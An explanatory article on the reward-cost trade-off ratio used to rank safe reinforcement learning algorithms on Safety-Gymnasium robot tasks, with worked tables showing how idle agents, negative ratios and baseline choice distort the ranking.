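# Reward-cost trade-off ratios for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and how variance penalties change the ranking

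## What is measured when a safe reinforcement learning algorithm is tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the action serves the task better. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts dangerous events such as collisions or steps into a forbidden area. Below, "reward" and "cost" mean totals for one episode, except where they refer explicitly to a single step.

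Testing a safe reinforcement learning algorithm therefore produces two scores, one for reward and one for cost, and ranking several algorithms requires weighing one score against the other. One way to do this is the trade-off ratio, which divides the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward. The ratio's usefulness depends on where the two scores come from.

### Reward, cost and the limit

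Reward and cost are scored separately because subtracting cost from reward would require the designer to choose a penalty before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer sets the fine too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise or lower the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that nobody can work out before training which fine will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a fine leads to unsafe behaviour, and with too severe a fine the agent may learn nothing.

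The standard formal statement of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that moves between states, where the current state and action fix the odds of the next state. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on them. In the form that Ray and colleagues use for their experiments, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d .$$

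Here π is the policy, τ is an episode it produces, and T is the last step. The reward and cost at step t are r_t and c_t, 𝔼 is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Many papers also multiply later steps by a discount factor so that they count less, but test results usually leave it out. For example, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem with discounting but reports undiscounted totals.

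The limit applies to the average cost per episode. With d = 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in every fifth episode and zero in the others complies, because its average is 20. Stricter formulations bound the probability of a bad episode or the average cost over the worst few, but the benchmark results below all concern average cost.

### One task: SafetyPointGoal1

Most published results come from simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of such simulations that extends OpenAI's Safety Gym, and Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Each simulation's name gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level. In SafetyPointGoal1, the Point robot, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat floor, performs the Goal task at difficulty level 1. In other tasks the robot must press buttons, push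 a box or drive in a circle. Other robots include a wheeled car and a four-legged walker.

In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked spot, whereupon a new spot appears elsewhere, and so on until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 scatters eight hazards over the floor, along with one vase that the robot may hit free of charge. The layout changes at random from episode to episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route. The reward at each step is

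$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t) + R_{\text{goal}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}],$$

where D is the distance to the goal, β a scaling factor and R_goal a bonus for arriving. The last factor equals 1 on the step when the robot arrives and 0 on every other step.

The hazards are circles on the floor that don't block the robot, but it incurs cost while inside one. Ray and colleagues count 1 for each unsafe step, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes the hazard cost in the same way. The Safety-Gymnasium page on obstacles gives a different formula, in which the cost grows as the robot nears the centre of the circle. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a cost of 49 means that the robot spent about 49 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards.

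A detour around a hazard reduces total reward because it takes time. Moving away from the goal doesn't directly reduce the total, because the progress terms between a goal's appearance and the robot's arrival sum to β times the distance closed, whatever the route. (The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* restarts the distance measurement when a new goal appears, so the jump to a distant goal isn't penalized.) In 1,000 steps, an agent that drives straight reaches more goals and collects more reward, but it also collects cost wherever a hazard lies on the straight line.

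How much time an agent loses by driving around hazards has to be measured. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode each for two agents on their own version of the Goal task. The agent trained without constraints drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The agent trained with a constrained algorithm drove around most of the hazards and reached 31. The difference was only two goals, though a single episode per agent proves little.

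Reward can also fall below zero, since a robot that moves away from its goal makes negative progress. An agent that does nothing has a reward and a cost that are both about zero.

### The agent that ignores cost

Measuring how much cost an algorithm removed requires an unconstrained baseline, which is an agent trained on the same task with reward alone. Two general-purpose algorithms usually serve as baselines.

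- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from a store of past experience and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions varied.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from fresh experience and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Ray and colleagues included agents that ignore cost to check that their tasks were not trivially safe. If such an agent stayed safe on a task, the task would not test safety algorithms. SafetyPointGoal1 clearly passes this check. Ji and colleagues report a reward of 26.32 and a cost of 48.20 for PPO, against the cost limit of 25 that they set for all their tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, report a reward of 27.47 and a cost of 49.15 for SAC. Both reward and cost are high for these baselines, and safety algorithms are designed to reduce the cost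 without losing too much of the reward.

The baseline only tends to fall in this corner. Papadopoulos and Vouros also ran PPO, under two sets of training parameters, and it earned less reward than SAC at a higher cost, so the starting point depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline also doesn't always earn the most reward. On the box-pushing task SafetyPointPush1, one of the constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested earned more than five times PPO's reward at less than half its cost, evidently because PPO had not learned to push the box very well.

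### From episodes to a line in a table

The table below gives the SafetyPointGoal1 results of Papadopoulos and Vouros. Unusually, the algorithms were not given the cost. They received the reward and 40 recorded runs in which a person steered the robot by keyboard without entering a hazard, and had to learn what to avoid from those runs. SafeQIL, the study's own method, lowers the estimated value of situations unlike those in the recordings. SAC-GAIL imitates the recordings. ICRL and VICRL infer a constraint from them and then train under it. "Setting 2" and "setting 7" are two sets of training parameters.

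| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC (unconstrained) | 27.47 ± 0.21 | 49.15 ± 2.21 |
| PPO, setting 2 (unconstrained) | 23.64 ± 1.64 | 60.99 ± 7.99 |
| PPO, setting 7 (unconstrained) | 26.70 ± 0.11 | 57.17 ± 1.68 |
| VICRL | 21.87 ± 1.20 | 62.97 ± 10.81 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | 23.21 ± 1.28 | 62.60 ± 9.87 |
| ICRL, setting 7 | −0.50 ± 4.93 | 42.80 ± 35.43 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 ± 1.65 | 44.80 ± 18.60 |
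| SafeQIL | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 ± 1.55 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Each entry for a trained agent condenses two rounds of averaging. Training involves chance, in the network's starting weights and in the actions the agent happens to try, and a number known as the seed fixes that chance. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each algorithm with three seeds, which gives three separate agents. After training they ran 40 evaluation episodes and averaged them, and they repeated this for every seed. If m_s is the average for seed s and S the number of seeds, then the table entry is

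$$\mu=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_s,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(m_s-\mu)^2},$$

and the authors print it as μ ± σ. Three agents with average costs of 30, 40 and 50 would appear as 40 ± 10. (Some software divides by S instead of S − 1, which with three seeds makes σ about 18 per cent smaller.)

So the figure after the ± describes how much separately trained agents differ, not how much one agent's episodes differ. An agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 80 from one episode to the next has the same average cost as one whose cost is always 40, but the difference matters greatly to anyone standing near the robot.

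An experiment outside safe reinforcement learning, with a real robot arm that learned from demonstrations, shows both kinds of variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of several learning methods under different training seeds. For one method, models trained with different seeds varied no more than repeated tests of a single model would. For another, models from four seeds failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance in the testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that in reinforcement learning, too, one algorithm on one task can produce very different agents from different seeds.

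The separation is imperfect because σ still includes some variation between episodes. If an agent's episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, its average over 40 episodes has a standard deviation of 30/√40, or about 4.7, even when there is no difference between seeds. Running more evaluation episodes reduces this variation, but only training more agents addresses real differences between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 episodes and ten seeds.

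Papers also differ in what they report after the ±. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) adds the variance within seeds to the variance across them. With a standard deviation of 30 between episodes and 10 between seeds, that method gives about 32, while Papadopoulos and Vouros would report about 10. Readers comparing error bars from two papers should check which kind each one uses.

These measurements describe only the finished agent, so the table leaves out whatever the robot ran into while it was learning. To cover that, Ray and colleagues recommend a third measurement, the average cost per step over all of training, which matters most if training takes place in the real world.

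### When one algorithm is plainly better

One algorithm dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and cost and better on at least one. Suppose algorithm A has a reward of 20 and a cost of 30, and algorithm B has a reward of 18 and a cost of 40. A dominates B, so nobody who wants more reward and less cost could prefer B. (Ray and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that meet the cost limit, but use the cost per step of training in place of the final cost.) If algorithm C has a reward of 12 and a cost of 15, neither A nor C dominates the other, because A has a higher reward and C has a lower cost.

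Both situations occur in the table above. SAC dominates PPO under either setting. It also dominates VICRL and ICRL with setting 2, so two methods designed for safety got less reward and more cost than one that was not. SafeQIL dominates ICRL with setting 7. The human demonstrator dominates all three learned agents with lower cost than SAC, so the learned agents still have much room for improvement. Neither SafeQIL nor SAC-GAIL dominates the other, because SAC-GAIL has 1.90 more reward and SafeQIL has 10.58 less cost.

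This is common. Ji and colleagues give SafetyPointGoal1 results for eight constrained algorithms, which make 28 pairs. In 14 of the pairs one algorithm dominates, and in the other 14 neither does. Four of the eight are left that no other constrained algorithm dominates:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 |
| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 |

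Each algorithm further down this list has a higher reward but also a higher cost. CPO, for example, scores 8.53 more in reward than CUP and 9.29 more in cost. Neither dominates the other, so ranking them requires a rule for weighing reward against cost. A cost limit of 25 is a blunt rule that excludes CPO and ranks the other three by reward. The trade-off ratio instead takes each algorithm's changes in reward and cost from the unconstrained baseline and divides one by the other.

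## How is safety gained per unit of reward lost calculated?

Papadopoulos and Vouros define the trade-off ratio in an appendix to their February 2026 paper, which also appeared in the proceedings of AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. They needed a rule for picking the best of several algorithms on each of several tasks.

### The study behind the ratio

The study concerns constraints that nobody has written down. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many real-world constraints are hard to specify mathematically, and they propose to learn them from the behaviour of an agent that already obeys them. Papadopoulos and Vouros work on the same problem, which is why their algorithms learn from demonstrations without seeing the cost. The four algorithms use the demonstrations in different ways:

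- ICRL, the method of Anwar and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, treats what looks undemonstrated as forbidden, and retrains the agent under that constraint.
- VICRL works in the same way but estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints.
- SAC-GAIL replaces the task reward with a score for resembling the demonstrations, which tests whether imitation alone is enough.
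- SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty in unfamiliar situations, and it limits their estimated value by reference to a demonstrated situation.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods like ICRL and VICRL alternate between learning the constraint and training the agent until the agent reproduces the demonstrations.

ICRL appears twice in the results because the authors ran it with two settings. Setting 2 was the best of the three published ICRL settings they tried, but it trains for only 500,000 steps. So they also ran ICRL with setting 7, the best of nine for VICRL, which allows 3 million steps. SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL train for 1 million.

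Besides SafetyPointGoal1, the study uses three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium:

- **SafetyPointCircle2.** The Point robot earns reward for driving fast around a marked circle. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* page lists four boundaries, and the robot incurs cost when it is outside them. An episode lasts 500 steps.
- **SafetyCarButton1.** A wheeled car must touch whichever of four buttons is the current goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page lists three sources of cost: pressing a wrong button, entering a hazard, and touching one of four moving obstacles called gremlins.
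- **SafetyCarPush2.** The car must push a box to a goal. As Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page explains, it earns reward both for approaching the box and for moving the box closer to the goal. Four hazards and four pillars produce the cost.

Every task used the same three seeds, 40 evaluation episodes, and SAC as the unconstrained baseline. SAC is a better baseline for SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL, which extend it, than for ICRL and VICRL, which use PPO.

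### From two scores to one

Let R_B and C_B be the baseline's mean reward and cost, and R_A and C_A those of algorithm A. The cost drop and the reward drop are

$$\Delta C=\frac{C_B-C_A}{C_B}\times 100,\qquad \Delta R=\frac{R_B-R_A}{R_B}\times 100,$$

and the trade-off ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R}.$$

On SafetyPointGoal1, SAC has a reward of 27.47 and a cost of 49.15, and SafeQIL has a reward of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22. So

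$$\Delta C=\frac{49.15-34.22}{49.15}\times100=30.4\%,\qquad \Delta R=\frac{27.47-5.27}{27.47}\times100=80.8\%,$$

$$\rho=\frac{30.4}{80.8}=0.38.$$

SafeQIL removed 0.38 per cent of the baseline's cost for every 1 per cent of the baseline's reward it lost. SAC-GAIL lost slightly less reward, 73.9 per cent, but removed only 8.9 per cent of the cost, so its ratio is 0.12. ICRL with setting 7 has a reward drop of 101.8 per cent, which exceeds 100 per cent because its reward, −0.50, is below zero.

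Papadopoulos and Vouros call an algorithm invalid and give it no ratio if its ΔC is negative, meaning that its cost is higher than the baseline's. This rule is necessary because the ratio ranks algorithms sensibly only when they reduce cost. If two algorithms both reduce cost and lose some reward, and the first dominates the second, then the first has at least as large a ΔC and no larger a ΔR, so its ratio cannot be lower.

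If both algorithms increase cost, this guarantee no longer holds. On SafetyPointGoal1, ICRL with setting 2 dominates VICRL, with 1.34 more reward and 0.37 less cost, but both have higher costs than SAC. Without the rule, ICRL would get a ratio of −1.76 and VICRL a ratio of −1.38, which would rank VICRL first even though it is worse. Dividing a negative number by a larger reward drop brings the result closer to zero, so an algorithm could improve its score by losing more reward.

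ICRL and VICRL would still be invalid if PPO replaced SAC as their baseline, because their costs would still be higher than the baseline's. ICRL's cost is 62.60, compared with 60.99 for PPO with setting 2, and VICRL's is 62.97, compared with 57.17 for PPO with setting 7.

### The ratios on four tasks

The table gives each trade-off ratio, followed in brackets by the percentage drops in cost and reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros computed the ratios from unrounded percentages, so dividing the printed figures can give a slightly different last digit.

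| | SafetyPointGoal1 | SafetyPointCircle2 | SafetyCarButton1 | SafetyCarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC reward | 27.47 | 58.81 | 19.49 | 1.50 |
| SAC cost | 49.15 | 392.20 | 299.27 | 245.36 |
| SafeQIL | **0.38** (30.4 / 80.8) | 1.71 (92.5 / 54.0) | 0.64 (76.6 / 119.5) | 0.54 (76.7 / 141.3) |
| ICRL, setting 2 | invalid (−27.4 / 15.5) | 1.06 (54.6 / 51.8) | 0.26 (25.8 / 98.4) | 0.17 (17.2 / 100.0) |
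| ICRL, setting 7 | 0.13 (12.9 / 101.8) | 1.06 (91.3 / 86.0) | 0.28 (51.2 / 181.2) | 1.16 (27.1 / 23.3) |
| VICRL | invalid (−28.1 / 20.4) | **1.78** (98.6 / 55.3) | 0.51 (88.4 / 172.4) | 0.11 (77.3 / 703.3) |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.12 (8.9 / 73.9) | 1.14 (91.3 / 79.8) | **0.68** (67.2 / 99.3) | **1.30** (64.1 / 49.3) |

SafeQIL leads on SafetyPointGoal1, VICRL on SafetyPointCircle2, and SAC-GAIL on both car tasks. The leads over SafeQIL are narrow on SafetyPointCircle2 (1.78 to 1.71) and SafetyCarButton1 (0.68 to 0.64).

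The human demonstrator's results provide a useful comparison, although the paper gives no ratio for that row. The person, using a keyboard, incurred no cost on any task, so ΔC is always 100 per cent. With rewards of 11.39, 24.28 and 14.11 on the first three tasks, the person's ratios are 1.71, 1.70 and 3.62. SafeQIL's 0.38 on SafetyPointGoal1, the best of the algorithms, is less than a quarter of the person's 1.71. On SafetyPointCircle2, VICRL's 1.78 is slightly better than the person's 1.70 because VICRL earned 2.01 more reward at a cost of only 5.49. On SafetyCarPush2, the person earned 7.46, far more than SAC, so there is no loss of reward to divide by.

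For ICRL on SafetyCarPush2, the paper's text gives setting 2 a 27 per cent cost reduction and setting 7 a 17 per cent one, but its tables and the table above reverse these figures. The paper's results and ratio tables agree with each other, which suggests that the error is in the text. It remains in the conference version of Papadopoulos and Vouros. The difference matters because one setting has a ratio of 1.16, the second highest on the task, and the other has 0.17.

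### The ratio as the slope of a line

Substituting the definitions of ΔC and ΔR into the ratio and rearranging gives

$$\rho=\frac{R_B}{C_B}\times\frac{C_B-C_A}{R_B-R_A}.$$

On a graph with reward on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, the second fraction is the slope of the line between the baseline and the algorithm, which is usually below and to the left of the baseline. This slope is the units of cost removed per unit of reward lost. For SafeQIL on SafetyPointGoal1, it is 14.93/22.20, or 0.67. The first fraction contains only the baseline's scores, so it is the same for every algorithm on a task. On SafetyPointGoal1 it is 27.47/49.15, or 0.559, and multiplying 0.559 by 0.67 gives the ratio of 0.38 again.

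Within one task, then, the percentages do not affect the order. As long as the baseline's reward is positive, ranking the valid algorithms by slope gives the same result as ranking them by ρ. The percentages matter only when someone compares ratios from different tasks, as the leading algorithms show:

| Task | Leader | Slope | R_B/C_B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | SafeQIL | 0.67 | 0.559 | 0.38 |
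| SafetyPointCircle2 | VICRL | 11.89 | 0.150 | 1.78 |
| SafetyCarButton1 | SAC-GAIL | 10.39 | 0.0651 | 0.68 |
| SafetyCarPush2 | SAC-GAIL | 212.69 | 0.00611 | 1.30 |

The slopes differ by a factor of more than 300, mostly because one point is a different share of SAC's reward on each task. SAC earned only 1.50 on SafetyCarPush2, so losing one point cuts its reward by 67 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent on SafetyPointGoal1. Multiplying the slope by R_B/C_B removes the units, so ρ would stay the same if a designer doubled every reward or counted every collision twice.

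The ratio depends on where the reward scale starts. If every agent on SafetyPointGoal1 received an extra 10 points per episode, SafeQIL's ratio would rise from 0.38 to 0.51 with no change in the robots' behavior. Every other valid ratio on the task would rise by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same, but comparisons with ratios from other tasks would change.

A slope also gives the direction from the baseline but not the distance. On SafetyPointCircle2, both versions of ICRL have a ratio of 1.06, even though the agent has a reward of 28.36 and a cost of 177.88 with setting 2, and a reward of 8.21 and a cost of 34.07 with setting 7. The ratios match because the two agents lie on almost the same line from SAC.

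There is a reason to care about the line itself. An operator who runs the baseline in some episodes and the safer agent in the others gets an average reward and an average cost somewhere on the line between them. Suppose the operator of the robot in SafetyPointGoal1 will accept SAC-GAIL's average cost of 44.80. SAC-GAIL itself earns 7.17 at that cost. Running SafeQIL in 29 per cent of episodes and SAC in the rest also gives an average cost of 44.80, but with an average reward of 21.0. In general, if two algorithms both reduce cost and lose reward, mixing the baseline with the one that has the higher ratio earns more reward at any average cost that both mixtures can reach. (This helps only if the average is what matters, since the robot is as reckless as ever in the episodes that SAC controls.)

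The argument applies only at or above the cost of the algorithm with the higher ratio. On SafetyCarPush2, SAC-GAIL clearly has the highest ratio, but no mixture of SAC and SAC-GAIL has an average cost below SAC-GAIL's 87.97, while SafeQIL's cost is 57.20. Papadopoulos and Vouros recognise this when they call SAC-GAIL's trade-off the most efficient on the task but prefer SafeQIL for applications that put strict safety ahead of efficiency.

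### What the authors used the ratio for

Papadopoulos and Vouros highlight one algorithm per task in their results. If every algorithm has a higher cost than SAC, they choose the one with the lowest cost; otherwise they choose the one with the best trade-off. On each of the four tasks, at least one algorithm reduced cost, so they always chose by trade-off.

The highlighted algorithm has the highest ratio in three tasks but not in SafetyCarButton1, where SafeQIL is highlighted although SAC-GAIL has a higher ratio. The stated reason is that SafeQIL ranks first on the pessimistic version of the ratio, which accounts for variation between seeds.

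The second use came earlier, during training, when hyperparameters (the settings fixed before a training run) were adjusted to improve the same trade-off. For ICRL and VICRL, the weight of one term in the constraint learning was chosen from eight values between 0.1 and 0.8, separately for each task. For SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL, a penalty on the network that judges resemblance to the demonstrations was chosen in the same way. The published ratios may therefore make the algorithms look better than they are, because the settings were selected partly for their ratios.

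They did not apply the ratio to their ablation study, in which they removed one component of SafeQIL at a time and retrained it on SafetyPointGoal1. They conclude that the complete algorithm has the most effective balance of reward and cost. The trade-off ratio, worked out from their means, points the other way:

| Version of SafeQIL | Reward | Cost | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.27 | 34.22 | 0.38 |
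| Without matching to similar demonstrated states | 3.74 | 30.25 | 0.45 |
| Without the "max" operation in the value limit | −10.62 | 15.47 | 0.49 |
| Without the limit on estimated values | 4.34 | 29.02 | 0.49 |
| Without the penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.07 | 44.99 | 0.09 |
| Without the training term for demonstrations | −3.71 | 8.41 | 0.73 |
| Without the standard SAC term | 2.67 | 15.42 | 0.76 |

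Five of the six reduced versions have a higher ratio than the complete algorithm. The paper's case for the complete version rests instead on its reward, which is the highest of the seven, and its cost, which varies much less between seeds than the cost of the versions without matching or without the value limit.

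## When does a high ratio fail to mean a better agent?

In the ablation study, the two reduced versions of SafeQIL with the highest trade-off ratios, 0.73 and 0.76, earned rewards of −3.71 and 2.67. Neither did much of the task. Their ratios are high because the formula gives a fairly good score to an agent that does nothing.

### An idle agent scores 1

On any task where standing still incurs no cost, an idle policy removes 100 per cent of the baseline's cost. It also earns about zero reward, losing 100 per cent of the baseline's, so its ratio is 100/100 = 1. Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test an idle agent, but their published means allow the comparison. On SafetyPointGoal1, the idle agent's ratio of 1.0 is well above the best algorithm's 0.38. On SafetyCarButton1, a moving gremlin might run into a parked car, so idling could incur some cost, but that cost would have to reach about 97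 per episode before the idle agent's ratio fell to the best algorithm's 0.68.

The algorithms look better on the other two tasks. All five ratios on SafetyPointCircle2 are above 1, as are two of the five on SafetyCarPush2. Across the four tasks, 11 of the 18 valid ratios are below 1.

If an algorithm loses some reward, its ratio exceeds 1 exactly when it keeps a larger share of the baseline's reward than of the baseline's cost. On SafetyPointGoal1, SafeQIL keeps 19 per cent of SAC's reward and 70 per cent of SAC's cost, so its ratio is below 1.

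Using a weighted coin to decide when to run SAC earns more reward than SafeQIL at the same average cost. Suppose an operator tosses the coin before each episode, runs SAC with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot parked. The average reward and average cost are then p times SAC's. With p = 34.22/49.15, or 69.6 per cent, the average cost equals SafeQIL's 34.22, and the average reward is 19.1, compared with SafeQIL's 5.27. The table repeats the calculation for the algorithm with the highest ratio on each task, assuming that a parked robot incurs no cost.

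| Task | Leader | Cost | Leader's reward | Reward of the coin toss at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | SafeQIL | 34.22 | 5.27 | 19.13 |
| SafetyPointCircle2 | VICRL | 5.49 | 26.29 | 0.82 |
| SafetyCarButton1 | SAC-GAIL | 98.15 | 0.14 | 6.39 |
| SafetyCarPush2 | SAC-GAIL | 87.97 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The ratio measures only average cost. By that measure, the coin toss beats the top-ranked algorithms on SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarButton1, even though it involves no safety training and nobody would deploy it. VICRL's result is very different on SafetyPointCircle2, where it evidently learned to circle inside the boundaries.

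An algorithm with a ratio below 1 can also raise its ratio by staying inactive more often. Running SafeQIL in half of the episodes on SafetyPointGoal1 and parking the robot in the rest would raise its ratio from 0.38 to 0.72. This matters because some training settings were chosen by the same trade-off, which can favour settings that make the robot less active.

Something similar happened when Papadopoulos and Vouros trained every algorithm on SafetyPointGoal1 with 40, 80, 160 and 320 recorded human runs. ICRL with setting 7 and 160 recordings had the highest ratio, 0.69, with a reward of −7.08 and a cost of 6.64. With the same recordings, SafeQIL had a reward of 11.30, a cost of 34.14 and a ratio of 0.52. The ICRL robot made negative progress overall, and an idle robot does better on both reward and cost.

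### Passive agents in other studies

Near-idle agents also appear in a task from Tomilin and colleagues, in which a six-legged robot must walk forward while keeping certain feet off the ground. At the hardest level, which restricts four of the six feet, unconstrained PPO had a reward of 15.6 and a cost of 135.9. Five of the seven safety algorithms had rewards between 0.0 and 0.1 and costs between 1.1 and 1.6. All five count as safe under the cost limit of 25 and have ratios of about 1.

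An agent can also appear safer partly because it does less, which is harder to spot. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, examined such a case in a driving simulator. They started from PPO-Lagrangian, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over its cost limit and lowers it otherwise. To this they added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They used descriptions of safe and dangerous driving.

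In the setting with the densest traffic and the largest map, the new method had fewer catastrophes, but Tetteh and Fleming conclude that passive driving may explain part of the improvement. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit. Catastrophes fell from 31.6 per cent of episodes to 19.4 per cent, with ten seeds per method and 50 test episodes per seed. However, 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes had zero cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

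We can estimate the size of that part from their figures. Of the 500 test episodes for each method, 143 were passive for the new method and 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. None of these can be a catastrophe, because their cost is zero. Leaving them out gives 97 catastrophes in 357 episodes (27.2 per cent) for the new method and 158 in 474 (33.3 per cent) for PPO-Lagrangian. The gap shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 6.2, so about half of it disappears. The estimate is crude, because nobody knows how many of the passive episodes would have ended badly if the car had driven more actively.

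The authors also report that the passive episodes came mainly from two of the ten seeds, which they do not name. Two seeds supply only 100 test episodes, so at least 43 of the 143 came from the other eight. The per-seed results suggest that the improvement does not rest on two passive agents alone:

- Nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with the new method than with PPO-Lagrangian.
- Whichever two seeds one removes from both methods, the remaining eight still show a gap of almost 7 points.

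The size of the gap is also uncertain because the catastrophe rate changed with retraining. It rose from 19.4 to 27.6 per cent of episodes when Tetteh and Fleming trained the same method again with five seeds.

They found a plainer case on a simulated racetrack with seven stages, where no car completed a stage in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost rose with progress along the track, with a correlation of 0.99. They therefore treat low cost with near-zero reward as degenerate behaviour rather than evidence of safe driving. Distance doesn't fully explain the costs, though, because four of the methods drove about equally far and their average costs still differed by a factor of 2.5.

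### Negative and undefined ratios

The formula divides two differences, and either can be negative. That gives four combinations:

| Cost against the baseline | Reward against the baseline | Example | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | SafeQIL, SafetyPointGoal1 | 0.38 |
| Lower | Higher | Human demonstrator, SafetyCarPush2 | −0.25 |
| Higher | Lower | VICRL, SafetyPointGoal1 | −1.38 (invalid) |
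| Higher | Higher | PPOSauté, Point Goal level 2 | 0.29 (invalid) |

Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOSauté, the algorithm in the last row, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget is left. The rule for invalid algorithms covers the last two rows, but no rule covers the second row, which contains the best agents.

On SafetyCarPush2, the human demonstrator has a reward of 7.46, compared with 1.50 for SAC. The reward "drop" is therefore −397 per cent, and the ratio is 100/−397, or −0.25. Sorting by ratio ranks the demonstrator below all five algorithms, including VICRL, which has a reward of −9.05 and a ratio of 0.11.

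Trained agents can land in the same place. Tomilin and colleagues report these means for their Point Goal task at level 2, from which the ratios follow:

| Agent | Reward | Cost | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 30.0 | 97.3 | – |
| PPOPID | 25.6 | 25.3 | 5.05 |
| PPOLag | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.09 |
| FOCOPS | 73.3 | 24.6 | −0.52 |
| P3O | 64.1 | 23.4 | −0.67 |

PPOLag is a version of PPO-Lagrangian, and PPOPID adjusts the same penalty more responsively. P3O raises a penalty whenever the agent breaks the constraint, and FOCOPS limits each change to the policy while bounding cost. FOCOPS earned almost three times PPOPID's reward at a slightly lower cost, so it dominates PPOPID, but ranking by ratio puts PPOPID first and FOCOPS near the bottom.

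The ratio is undefined when an agent's reward equals the baseline's, and useless when the two are close. On Point Push at level 1, FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 and a cost of 24.4, compared with 64.5 and 227.7 for PPO, which gives FOCOPS a ratio of 288. If its reward had been 0.4 higher, its ratio would have been −288.

Better training can also change the sign. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPOLag's clip setting, which limits how far the policy moves in one update. On Point Push, PPOLag earned 25.3 with the default clip of 0.3 and 81.2 with a clip of 0.1, at almost the same cost. Measured against the published PPO result, the improvement turns a ratio of 1.47 into one of −3.44. (PPO itself used the default clip, so a better-tuned baseline might have restored the positive sign.)

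A negative baseline reward causes a different error, because dividing by it reverses the sign of ΔR. In Tetteh and Fleming's dense-traffic experiment, the agent improved on both scores, with mean reward rising from −653 to −468 and mean cost falling from 149.8 to 105.1. But with PPO-Lagrangian as the baseline, the formula gives a 28 per cent drop in reward and a ratio of 1.05, which looks like an ordinary trade-off.

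All these cases require checking whether an agent dominates the baseline before computing a ratio. An agent that does should rank above agents that gave up reward to lower their cost, and the ratio cannot rank several dominating agents against each other.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline also affects comparisons where all the signs are correct. On SafetyPointCircle2, the human demonstrator earned a reward of 24.28 at zero cost, and SafeQIL earned 27.06 at a cost of 29.28, so neither dominates the other. SafeQIL's ratio is slightly higher, 1.71 against 1.70, and ranking it first means counting 2.78 extra points of reward as worth 29.28 points of cost.

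That exchange rate comes from SAC, whose cost on this task is 392.20, rather than from anyone's choice. If SAC had the same reward but a cost below about 364, the person would have ranked above SafeQIL. The order of two agents can therefore depend on a third agent's cost.

The two PPO agents that Papadopoulos and Vouros trained can replace SAC as the starting point. On SafetyPointGoal1 the three valid algorithms come out as follows:

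| Baseline | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | ICRL, setting 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| PPO, setting 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| PPO, setting 7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

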